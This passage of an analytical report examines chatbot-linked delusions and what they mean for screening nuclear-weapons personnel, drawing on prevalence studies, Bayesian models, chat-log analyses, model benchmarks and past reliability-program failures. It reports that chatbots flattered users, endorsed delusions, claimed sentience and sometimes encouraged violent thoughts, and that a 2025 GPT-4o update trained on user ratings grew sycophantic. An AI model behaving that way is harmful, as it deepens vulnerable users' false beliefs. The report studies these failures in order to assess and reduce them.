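| Vanderbilt | 215,712 mental health patients over 40 months | Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 0.013% |
| Central Denmark | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients over almost three years | Any mental illness that chatbot use seemed to worsen | 0.07% |
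| OpenAI | Everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | 0.07% |
| Anthropic | Almost 1.5 million Claude conversations | Potential distortion of the user's sense of reality | 0.08% |

Three of the four shares are nearly the same, which is a coincidence. They describe patients, users and conversations, and they count different things.

OpenAI's 0.07 percent is about five times Vanderbilt's 0.013 percent, but that ratio can't show that doctors record only one case in five, because the two figures don't describe the same condition in the same people over the same period. Vanderbilt's patients were already in mental health care, so they were presumably much more likely than the average ChatGPT user to become psychotic. But they were counted only if they had both a diagnosis and a documented link to a chatbot, neither of which OpenAI required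 for its count.

Neither figure gives an operator's risk. The Vanderbilt figure is a share of patients, and people who don't need mental health care could be much less likely to develop a chatbot-linked delusion. To estimate their risk, researchers would have to follow a sample of the general population, and Shah and Morrin say such studies are still needed.

### Heavy use among people at risk

Surveys can reach people who are not patients. The most relevant one so far is reported in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026). In July 2025, Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They excluded people who failed attention checks or skipped too many questions, leaving 952, of whom 846 had used generative AI.

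Buck and Maheux measured risk with the brief version of the Prodromal Questionnaire, which has 21 items about the mild, early symptoms that can come before psychosis. Respondents also rate how much each symptom distresses them. Buck and Maheux treated a distress score of 20 or more as "elevated risk." Twenty-eight percent of the sample scored that high, far more than will ever become psychotic. A high score means only that a clinician who examined the person would be more likely to find a real risk.

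People at elevated risk were no more likely than the others to have tried generative AI, but those who had tried it used it more often. The table covers the 241 users at elevated risk and the 605 at low risk, leaving out a few who did not answer a question.

| Answer | Elevated risk | Low risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 |
| Starts six or more conversations on a day of use | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.10 |
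| Last used one on the day of the survey | 42.7% | 30.5% | 1.70 |
| Typically spends over 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 |
| Thinks of an AI system as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 |

People at elevated risk were about 2.2 times as likely as those at low risk to use chatbots several times a day, and only 1.4 times as likely to have used one on the day of the survey. The odds ratio for using chatbots several times a day is higher, at 2.56, because it compares odds, which are the number of people who do something divided by the number who do not. Among people at elevated risk, 53 used chatbots that often and 188 did not, so the odds were 0.28. Among those at low risk, the odds were 60 to 544, or 0.11.

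The difference in session length could easily be due to chance, although the paper's abstract lists long use among the significant findings. The result matters for screening because published cases tend to involve very long sessions, so someone writing a screening question might ask about hours of use. But half an hour is a low threshold for long use, and the survey was not designed to identify the few people who stay up all night.

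People's reasons for using chatbots distinguished the low-risk and elevated-risk groups at least as well as how often they used them. Of the motives Buck and Maheux asked about, emotional support correlated most strongly with risk scores (0.33, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But of the people who thought of an AI system as a therapist, 133 were at low risk and 112 were at elevated risk. Frequent use is also an unreliable warning sign. Of the 113 people who used chatbots several times a day, 60 were at low risk, and most people at elevated risk used chatbots less often.

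The survey also asked about beliefs that resemble delusions. Among users at elevated risk, around 24 percent agreed that AI helped them make sense of secret messages intended only for them, and 18 percent agreed that they had discovered hidden truths about the world through it. Among low-risk users, the shares were 7 and 4 percent. These shares are high for such odd statements, even in the low-risk group, and some respondents may have read the statements loosely. Other items were less odd. For example, 15 percent of the low-risk group agreed that AI is at its core an attempt by powerful people to control the world, and plenty of people without any delusion might agree with that.

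### Does heavy use lead to illness?

Like most of the case reports, the survey cannot rule out that developing symptoms lead to heavy chatbot use, because it took place at a single point in time. Another factor may also cause both. For example, a lonely person who sleeps badly has more time to use a chatbot at night and is also more prone to unusual experiences. Buck and Maheux accept both possibilities and note that earlier studies had linked psychosis risk to intensive internet use in general.

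A much larger survey, of more than 20,000 American adults, has the same problem. Daily users of generative AI scored modestly higher for depression than non-users, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Frequent Generative AI Use Linked to Increased Depressive Symptoms*. The link was strongest among people aged 25 to 64 and those who used AI mainly for personal purposes. The survey measured depression, not psychosis, and did not establish whether AI use made people depressed or depressed people used more AI.

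The Vanderbilt study has a comparison group of chatbot users who came to no apparent harm, but everyone in that group was also psychotic. The comparison may therefore help explain which patients are vulnerable to chatbots, though it cannot show whether chatbot users are more likely than other people to become psychotic.

To test whether chatbot use is linked to psychosis, researchers could ask a large group of healthy people about their use and follow them to see who becomes ill. This would be expensive because psychosis is rare. If three in 10,000 people developed it each year, following 10,000 people for a year would yield about three cases, too few to compare heavy users with light ones. A cheaper method is to match people who have just become psychotic with healthy people of the same age and background, and compare how much each group used chatbots beforehand. The researchers would need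 chat logs or other dated records, since patients may remember that period poorly, and they would have to separate use that began before the first symptoms from use that began after them.

Without such evidence, heavy use is at most a weak sign of elevated risk. *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review of how chatbots might feed delusions, concludes that no reported case has established that AI caused a delusion. Chatbots may still have a real effect, especially on people who are already becoming ill, but its size cannot be estimated from the current figures.

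### RAND's view of the scale

The research organization RAND examined how common chatbot-linked delusions might be as part of its work on national security. RAND found 49 documented cases, according to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*. RAND's *Manipulating Minds* says that the evidence is "sparse and uneven", which limits confident estimates of scale, and that estimates depend largely on how the condition is defined.

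In the Vanderbilt data, the rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. Counting only patients in whom the chatbot set off new symptoms would give three cases, or one patient in about 72,000. Counting everyone whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use gives one in 7,700. Counting all psychotic delusions about AI would give one in about 3,900, almost 19 times the lowest rate.

Forecasting the number of cases is even harder. According to RAND, the leading theory is that a sycophantic chatbot and a vulnerable user reinforce each other's statements over many conversations. A forecast based on this theory would require knowing how many people use chatbots, what share of them are vulnerable, what share of those talk to a chatbot for long enough, and what share of those then develop a delusion they would not otherwise have had. Companies know the number of users fairly well. If the highest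 plausible estimate for each of the other three quantities were ten times the lowest, the highest forecast would be 1,000 times the lowest.

RAND's judgment that near-term effects on key national security roles are unlikely still seems reasonable, since there is no obvious reason chatbots would affect operators more than other people. But even an average risk would be a concern in a job where one person's delusion could do great harm.

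### How a screened workforce differs

Reliability programs already keep out most people with a known psychotic illness, and someone with serious symptoms would find it difficult to hold down an operator's demanding job under observation. For both reasons, chatbot-linked delusions should be rarer among operators than among Vanderbilt's patients, and probably rarer than among ChatGPT users in general.

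That protection is limited because some people are having their first psychotic episode. A rule that rejected everyone with an earlier episode would still have admitted up to 17 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, though some of them might have been rejected for other reasons, such as drug use.

The early symptoms of schizophrenia and related disorders typically appear between the late teens and the mid-twenties, as Buck and Maheux note, and people that age are also among the keenest users of generative AI. Stephan Taylor, who chairs psychiatry at the University of Michigan's medical center, is especially worried about chatbots' effects on people whose age and circumstances already make them prone to psychosis, according to Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*. The armed forces recruit heavily from this age group, which includes many guards, technicians and junior missile officers. A clean psychiatric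 record is less useful to screeners at 22 than at 45, because a 22-year-old is still at the age when these disorders usually appear.

The Harvard Gazette discusses lost sleep and isolation among other explanations for "AI psychosis", so night work and long periods away from family may add to the risk, with or without a chatbot. An operator who started to have strange experiences would have more to lose than most people by telling a doctor, so medical records may undercount cases among operators even more than among the public.

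## What models and tests of chatbots show about how delusions grow

The leading explanation for chatbot-linked delusions is a feedback loop. Suppose a technician half suspects that a colleague is tampering with equipment and mentions this to a chatbot. The chatbot praises the technician for noticing and lists other possible signs of tampering. The technician now feels surer and asks about one of those signs, so the next reply starts from the assumption that the tampering is real. Over hundreds of messages, a passing suspicion can become a certainty without anyone else having had a chance to question it.

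Each step in the loop is plausible, but that does not show that the loop produces delusions. Reliability programs also need to know whether it would do so in people with good judgment, since they try to select such people.

### A model of a perfectly rational user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, studied this with a mathematical model. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning someone who revises every belief exactly as probability theory prescribes. Applied to the technician, each round of the conversation has four steps:

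1. The technician voices an opinion. Someone who is 60 percent sure of tampering voices that suspicion 60 percent of the time and the opposite view the rest of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two new facts, such as two entries in the day's maintenance log. Each looks either suspicious or ordinary.
3. The chatbot mentions one entry. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion the technician has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
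4. The technician updates the belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

The update follows Bayes' rule:

new odds of tampering = old odds × (chance of such an entry if there is tampering ÷ chance of such an entry if there is none)

In the simulations the suspicion is false, but the user starts undecided, at 50 percent. An entry looks suspicious 60 percent of the time if there is tampering and 40 percent of the time if there is none, so each suspicious entry multiplies the user's odds of tampering by 1.5. The first raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, or 60 percent confidence, and the second raises them to 2.25, or 69 percent. Twelve in a row take the user past 99 percent, the point at which Chandra and colleagues count a "catastrophic delusional spiral." An ordinary entry divides the odds by 1.5, cancelling one suspicious entry.

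Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, hardly any users became 99 percent sure of the false belief. The share was significantly higher when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and reached half when all replies were sycophantic. In that last case, the replies carry no information about the truth, and the outcome depends on which opinion the user voices first. A chatbot that made things up at random misled fewer people than the sycophantic one.

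It is hard to say where real chatbots fall on this scale. Chandra and colleagues cite a test that put sycophancy at 50 to 70 percent in leading models, but that test measured how often a chatbot changed its answer when the user objected, including when the user was right. Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues note in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) that chatbots gave up a right answer for a wrong one in only about 15 percent of cases.

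### Why truthful replies are not enough

In the simulations, stopping chatbots from making things up reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because a truthful chatbot can still mention some truths and leave out others.

In the model, at least one of the two log entries looks suspicious on 64 percent of days, even with no tampering. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot can therefore back up a suspicion 64 percent of the time, while an impartial one would do so 40 percent of the time. If the technician voices the opposite view, the sycophantic chatbot mentions a suspicious entry only when both look suspicious, on 16 percent of days.

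The overall effect depends on how often the technician voices the suspicion, which depends on how confident they already are in it. At 50 percent confidence, the next reply has a 40 percent chance of supporting the false belief, just as with an impartial chatbot, and the technician tends to move toward the truth. Above about 71 percent confidence, that chance exceeds half, and the average reply strengthens the false belief. Three suspicious entries in a row are enough to pass this tipping point. If only 60 percent of the replies are sycophantic, the tipping point rises to about 85 percent. An impartial chatbot has no tipping point, because its replies are more likely to support the truth however confident the technician becomes.

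Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how much to trust it. Far fewer of them spiraled, but the risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 percent of replies were sycophantic. At higher levels, the users recognized the sycophancy. They had more trouble with a sycophantic chatbot that told the truth than with one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to recognize.

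### What the model implies for screening, and what it leaves out

The PRP looks for mental alertness and sound judgment, but the model suggests that sound reasoning alone may not protect a person who relies on one selective source. Knowing about the problem may not be enough either. The patient who worked in medicine, for example, already understood how language models operate.

A well-founded starting opinion helps a good deal. A technician who began at 1 percent confidence would need 23 suspicious entries in a row to pass 99 percent, instead of 12. Training gives operators such opinions about their equipment, but probably not about whether a chatbot is conscious, the most common delusional theme in the accounts sent to the Human Line Project.

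The model explains mistaken confidence better than it explains illness. An ideal Bayesian will change their mind given enough contrary evidence, but a person with a delusion keeps the belief despite it. The technician's certainty might be the start of a delusion, or it might end the next morning when a colleague explains the log. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a later mathematical model in which such a recovery is possible if the outside evidence is strong and genuine.

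The user in Chandra et al.'s model has no colleagues or other sources of information. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) points out that friends, relatives and clinicians may offer the doubt and friction that a chatbot does not. Operators work in teams and follow written procedures, which should slow the feedback loop if the belief comes up at work.

Simulated users also don't lose sleep, whereas most of the patients in the case reports did. An exhausted person may weigh evidence much less well than an ideal Bayesian. On the other hand, most people don't spend 100 rounds asking a chatbot about the same suspicion.

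### What delusional users' chat logs show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes chat logs collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through the Human Line Project. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o where the model was known. The researchers listed 28 behaviors and had a language model check every message for them. In a sample, its judgments matched the human majority's about 78 percent of the time.

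Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 percent of theirs, and attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent. Moore and colleagues report in one place that more than 70 percent of chatbot messages showed some form of sycophancy, and in another that more than 80 percent did. But they counted summarizing what the user had just said as sycophancy, which good listeners also do. They also had no logs from healthy users for comparison, so the chatbots may have flattered healthy users about as much.

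After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as it did after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who talk for hours may be more likely to become attached.

The replies to violent thoughts are the most worrying for a reliability program. Users expressed such thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot encouraged the thoughts in a third of cases, according to the paper's summary and chart. Elsewhere, the paper gives 17 percent, which may be confused with the 16.7 percent of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. A few users probably account for most of the 82 messages, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for chatbots in general.

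Several of the same researchers then used the logs to look for the feedback loop. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model that uses earlier messages to predict whether the next one will endorse a delusion. The model predicted much better when it included the influence of the chatbot's messages on the user's, which the loop requires. The researchers also estimated how long each kind of influence lasted and how large it was on average.

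| Influence | Messages until it halves | Average effect on the odds of endorsing a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | × 1.5 |
| User on the user's own later messages | 2.4 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 | × 3.0 |

Users had the strongest immediate effect, but it faded almost at once. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies had the largest influence overall. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it. If that is right, starting a new conversation should weaken the loop, unless the chatbot's memory feature brings back the old material.

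The analysis shows which messages tended to come first, but this doesn't establish causation. A user who was becoming manic for other reasons might produce a similar pattern. Deliberately giving people delusions to test this would be unethical, as Mehta and colleagues note, so this kind of evidence may be the best available.

### How chatbots do in tests

Researchers can, however, experiment on the chatbots. *The Psychogenic Machine*, an early attempt from September 2025, tested eight models on 16 scripted dialogues of 12 turns each. The scripts moved from everyday loneliness or curiosity to a fixed delusion and then to a plan of action. On a scale from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (amplifies it), the models averaged 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 0.26, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, at 1.34. GPT-4o scored 1.08, and its successor GPT-5 scored 0.42.

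The models suggested getting help in about a third of the turns where it was called for. They did so less often in scripts heading toward property damage or harm to others than in those heading toward suicide. When the user operates a dangerous system, property damage and harm to others are the outcomes that matter most to other people.

Scripted messages don't change in response to the chatbot's replies and may not resemble what a deluded person would write. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations instead. They took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 users and had older and newer models write the chatbot's next reply at each point. Another model, GPT-5.1, then checked the replies for 16 behaviors. The table covers three of these behaviors and gives the share of replies that showed each one.

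| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Attaches grand significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 49.1% |
| Replies in the original chats | 85.4% | 81.1% | 81.8% |

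The researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative. OpenAI's models got worse between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o and then much better. Google's improved less, and Grok 4.20, one of the newer models in the test, endorsed delusions more often than GPT-4o. The choice of chatbot therefore matters at least as much as its age. An OpenAI model did the grading, which could favor OpenAI's products, but probably not by enough to explain gaps this large. The test does not cover models released since.

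In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 30 fictional users with profiles based on 40 reported cases. Each user had 16-turn conversations with six chatbots, growing more distressed and finally talking about harming themselves or others. In one version of the conversations the user was only distressed, and in the other the user also had a delusion.

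GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 went along with a user's delusion in fewer than 5 percent of turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 percent, and three smaller open models in 53 to 61 percent. One of the small models, OLMo-3-7B, suggested getting help at least once during the dangerous final turns in 66 percent of conversations with users who were only distressed, but in 22 percent with users who were also deluded. It recognized the distress about equally well in both cases when asked to rate it. Developers can't fix this just by telling a model to look out for distress. Telling it to check for delusions and how to reply did help, but OLMo-3-7B still missed 80 percent of the delusional turns.

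The weakness of open models could matter in this setting because an organization can run them on its own closed network, which is attractive if its work is sensitive. The open models in this test were fairly small, and some were old, so larger and newer ones may do better.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse in *DelusionEval*, where it endorsed delusions in 11.9 percent of replies. The two tests graded replies differently, and they also gave the chatbots different starting points. Each chatbot started a new conversation in *Lost in Delusion*, but in *DelusionEval* it continued one in which another chatbot had often already endorsed the delusion. A model that rarely begins to endorse a delusion may still have trouble stopping once earlier replies have endorsed it, which fits what Mehta and colleagues found about chatbots' consistency with their earlier replies.

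### Do long conversations make chatbots worse?

Longer conversations seem to make chatbots behave worse. *DelusionEval* tested this with GPT-5.4 and found a moderate effect. With 350 more earlier messages from the same conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviors, which include endorsing delusions and claiming sentience, by about 4 percentage points. Sycophancy did not clearly change.

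*Lost in Delusion* found that a chatbot was less likely to suggest getting help the more turns in a row it had accepted a deluded user's premises. With users who were distressed but not deluded, accepting their account made such suggestions slightly more likely.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that each reply may look harmless while the whole conversation shows someone becoming psychotic. A reviewer who saw only part of a log might therefore miss the problem. Chatbots could track delusional language themselves. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that such language grew much less when the chatbot's replies took account of a running score of it.

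Most of these tests stop after about 20 messages. Some people in the chat-log study exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a few months, so the tests may well understate the effect of length.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot's behavior can also change overnight. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

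The cause was the training. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and adjusting the models to produce more replies like those that score well. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

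OpenAI did not catch the problem before release because none of its tests measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It did not announce the update prominently because it expected the change to be subtle.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Within two days, one company's training decision therefore changed how a chatbot responded to a very large number of people, possibly including both members of some two-person teams.

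The update can explain only a small part of the reported delusions, because it was in use for less than a week. *DelusionEval* tested a GPT-4o version from November 2024, five months before the update, and that version endorsed delusions in more than a third of its replies. The previous version, which replaced the update, was less sycophantic but far from safe for someone developing a delusion.

### Why "heavy use" is not one exposure

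*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with a simulated user in 56 conversations of 20 turns. The tests used both the ordinary ChatGPT website and the API, which other software uses to reach the model. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behavior per turn as GPT-5, although GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. GPT-4o was nearly twice as bad through the API as on the website.

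They also compared their October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with August results on the same 14 opening prompts. The August results came from SpiralBench, an earlier test by team member Sam Paech. In August, harmful behaviors outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name was the same.

A screening question about hours of use would not show which model an operator uses or how long each conversation lasts. Suppose two operators, one using GPT-4o and the other GPT-5.4, each receive 100 replies while pursuing a delusional idea. At the rates in *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o would endorse the idea about 37 times and GPT-5.4 about once, but both operators would truthfully report the same amount of use. One long conversation may also carry more risk than many short ones with the same total hours.

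For the same reason, a threshold for heavy use based on one year's users may not suit the next year's. Buck and Maheux surveyed young adults in July 2025, before GPT-5 came out. To learn what an operator had been exposed to, a certifying official would have to ask which chatbot the operator used, when, for how long at a stretch and about what. Even then, the operator might not know that the model had changed.

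## Unstable people the Personnel Reliability Program missed

Asking operators about their chatbot use would help only if they answered honestly, or if someone else who knew the truth reported it. The PRP's history gives reasons to doubt both. In several cases, a disturbed or dishonest person stayed on duty until a death, a crime or chance exposed the problem.

### The Bangor cases

The best-known failures involved the Navy's submarine base at Bangor, Washington, where 1,024 PRP-certified people were responsible for about 1,700 nuclear weapons. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) describes four men with ties to the base who had held PRP certification and who killed themselves, other people or both between January 1989 and January 1990.

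Patrick Jelly was an 18-year-old Marine who guarded the base's weapons facility and had clearance to know where the weapons were. On the evening of January 14, 1989, he shot himself in a guard tower. For several weeks before that, he had talked about killing himself, pierced his arms with a needle and thread, and said he was a reincarnated soldier from the Vietnam War.

Navy documents contained more signs, Sauter reported the following January in the newspaper article *Navy eyes evaluations for nuclear clearances*. Jelly had reportedly put a string noose around his neck, loaded his rifle improperly on guard duty and claimed to have murdered someone. One Marine told investigators that Jelly had "acted a little crazy at times." Apparently nobody told the officials who ran the PRP at the base, and Jelly went on guarding nuclear warheads.

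His fellow servicemen later told the Navy that they had kept quiet about his talk of suicide and reincarnation because he was always "joking around," according to GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), which describes the case without naming him.

This is the closest precedent for an operator who voices a delusion at work and whose colleagues do not report it, though nobody knows whether Jelly believed what he said about Vietnam. The noose and the needle were worrying whether or not he believed it, and Abrams thinks a report of his behavior would have led to his decertification. Different Marines may have seen different signs, so perhaps none of them knew the whole list, and each sign could pass for a joke on its own. A Marine who announced today that ChatGPT had revealed his past life might well go unreported too.

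Colleagues of Shyam Drizpaul, a 23-year-old technician who worked on the missile launch equipment of the submarine Michigan, knew that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun, claimed to be a trained assassin and talked about having no problem killing anyone. None of this reached his superiors. In January 1990 he shot two crewmates dead, killed a pawnshop clerk while trying to get another pistol, and then killed himself. A lawyer for his family disputed that account and argued that Drizpaul was a murder victim too. The Navy concluded that the PRP's continuing evaluation had clearly failed.

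Tommy Metcalf, 34, did a similar job on the submarine Alaska. In July 1989 he suffocated an elderly couple in their home after answering an advertisement they had placed. According to Sauter, Metcalf had been a prime suspect in the shotgun killing of his girlfriend before he joined the Navy, but he passed the background checks because police never arrested or charged him. Abrams mentions no warning signs that Metcalf's crewmates noticed. A Navy review reportedly found no problem with his screening. That may be correct, because officials can follow every step of a procedure and still certify a dangerous person.

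Abrams gives the least detail about Commander William Pawlyk, who stabbed a man and a woman to death in the summer of 1989. Pawlyk had spent five years on a nuclear submarine and had held a command at Bangor, but by then he headed a reserve unit in Portland, Oregon. His case is weak evidence that the program failed, because Abrams reports no warning signs and does not make clear whether Pawlyk still had nuclear duties.

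### What GAO found

GAO visited four nuclear sites between late 1990 and early 1992. The Pentagon official in charge of nuclear matters told its investigators that reports from peers rarely alerted supervisors to a problem. The rules at the time did not require such reports. Navy investigators had noted "with serious concern" how reluctant servicemen were to inform on one another.

A second weakness was the training of monitors, who run the program day to day and collect information from hospitals, mental health clinics and personnel offices. Certifying officials depend on them to learn of problems. One site held monthly training sessions, but others had no formal training. A contractor's study in 1989 had already found that most monitors learned on the job.

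The rules also gave certifying officials little guidance on how recent or serious bad behavior had to be to disqualify someone. Officials had certified people with drunk-driving convictions and people who had admitted using drugs before they joined the service. At one site, GAO read 54 personnel records and found pre-service drug use in six, five of them involving marijuana. The sixth record gave no details, but the person's medical file showed that they had twice admitted to using marijuana 20 to 30 times in high school.

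None of the six was necessarily unsafe, and 54 records from one site cannot give an error rate for the whole program. More seriously, officials did not record in the files why they had accepted these people, so nobody could check afterwards whether an official had weighed the drug use or overlooked it. If a new rule required officials to look for "heavy use" of chatbots without defining it, their files would probably have the same gap.

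The Pentagon was already rewriting its rules, and the draft GAO described required formal training for certifying officials, monitors and medical staff. It allowed drug use before service only if the drug was marijuana or something similar and the person had used it no more than six times, and it required officials to record the basis for their decisions. It also called for a new background investigation every five years, which the Navy had not required at all. Most relevant to Jelly's case, members would have to report worrying behavior in others, and keeping quiet could cast doubt on their own reliability.

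Abrams had wanted more, including an interview designed to assess emotional stability and a standard psychological test, which the PRP manual still lacks.

### Exam cheating at Malmstrom

Two decades later, a duty to report did little to expose cheating among missile officers. Air Force investigators were looking into alleged drug use by several officers, three of them from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, when they found answers to a monthly proficiency test on the officers' phones. According to the *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), four officers were at the center of a ring that shared answers by text message, and the cheating may have begun as early as November 2011. A review substantiated 79 of 88 cases, including some involving officers who knew about the cheating but had not taken part.

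By January 2014, 92 officers had been implicated so far, almost half of the base's missile crew force. Officials suspected about 40 of them of cheating, and the others had probably known about it without reporting it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *92 missileers implicated in cheating scandal*. "If one person had spoken up, this could have been very different," Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James told reporters that March.

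The officers had reasons not to report the cheating. The pass mark was 90 percent, but some commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so officers felt they needed 100. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, investigators also concluded that leaders had tacitly condoned rule-bending while demanding perfection. A young officer could reasonably have doubted that anyone wanted to hear about the cheating.

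Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who led the command responsible for the missiles, then had every missile crew member asked whether they knew of any cheating, which the PRP required them to disclose. This is the nearest precedent for asking every member a question about chatbots. Nobody outside Malmstrom reported any cheating. Reporters at the briefing found this hard to believe, since officers had described cheating as part of the culture. Wilson replied that the evidence from the phones had not led to other bases. The answers alone cannot show whether there was no cheating elsewhere or nobody admitted it.

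### The LSD ring at F.E. Warren

Airmen who guarded nuclear missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming secretly bought, shared and used LSD and other drugs for months before anyone in authority noticed, according to court records obtained by the Associated Press (Los Angeles Times, 2018). The Air Force disciplined 14 of them, and courts-martial convicted six of using or distributing LSD.

The ring leader's first rule was "No social media at all." In March 2016 one member broke it by posting a Snapchat video of himself smoking marijuana, which led investigators to the ring. Routine drug tests would not have detected the LSD, because the Pentagon had dropped it from the standard tests in December 2006 after years of very few positive results.

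That decision may have been sensible at the time, but it shows how a program can overlook a problem because it has been rare. No one accused the airmen of using drugs on duty, and an Air Force spokesman said that multiple checks kept impaired people from reporting for work. Still, one airman testified that LSD had made him paranoid and panicked for hours.

### Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory, worked outside the nuclear program. The FBI concluded in 2008 that he had mailed the anthrax letters of 2001. He killed himself that year as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) reports that a panel of psychiatric experts studied his records on a judge's orders and found the FBI's case persuasive. The panel also concluded that his history of mental problems should have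 disqualified him from working with dangerous pathogens.

Ivins had not disclosed his mental illness on medical forms, and officials did not follow up on troubling behavior, The Washington Times (2011) reported. But the panel found, in a passage quoted by Good Morning America, that the disqualifying information was "readily available in the medical record" and that staff could have obtained it if they had pursued it.

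Ivins also told a co-worker by email that he had "incredible paranoid, delusional thoughts at times" and feared he might not be able to control his behavior, according to the Department of Justice. Unlike most people with delusions, he apparently recognized that he had them, at least some of the time, but he still left his illness off the forms.

### Why colleagues keep quiet

After the FBI named Ivins, a National Research Council committee examined how laboratories could spot people like him. Its report, *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), found that most people who go on to do serious harm show some warning sign first. Colleagues are best placed to notice it, but are likely to miss it without training.

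People who notice a warning sign do not always report it. The committee heard from two ombuds, who handle workplace complaints confidentially. Their research suggested that people weigh the official rules against how colleagues actually behave, and consider whether they trust the supervisor and whether the complaint system seems safe and credible. They found no single procedure that would get everyone to come forward. The committee added that requiring reports does not work without trust, and that a requirement imposed after an incident can backfire if staff see it as punishment.

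Under the PRP, reporting a friend can lead to them losing their duties and leave a permanent mark on their record. The airline pilots' union has tried to reduce similar consequences for pilots. When colleagues are worried about a pilot, trained union volunteers talk to the pilot privately and keep no written records. Under some of its agreements, the union tells management nothing about individual cases. Pilots may find this system easier to use than a formal report, but the employer may never learn that a pilot was unwell. A PRP certifying official has to vouch for each person, and could hardly accept being kept uninformed in this way.

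Hindsight also makes the missed signs look clearer than they were. Many 18-year-old Marines presumably say odd things and come to no harm, and nobody investigates them afterwards. If colleagues passed on every strange remark, officials would receive reports about many healthy people for each one like Jelly.

### Which failures private chatbot use would repeat

The cases involve different failures, and some are more likely than others to happen again with chatbots.

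| Case | What went wrong | Who knew beforehand | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelly | Peers' silence | Fellow Marines | His suicide |
| Drizpaul | Peers' silence | Fellow sailors | Three killings and his suicide |
| Metcalf | No disqualifying record | Police in an earlier case | Two killings |
| Exam cheating | Concealment, peers' silence | Dozens of officers | A drug investigation |
| LSD ring | Concealment | Members of the ring | A Snapchat video |
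| Ivins | Concealment, ignored records | A co-worker, and clinicians through his records | The anthrax investigation |

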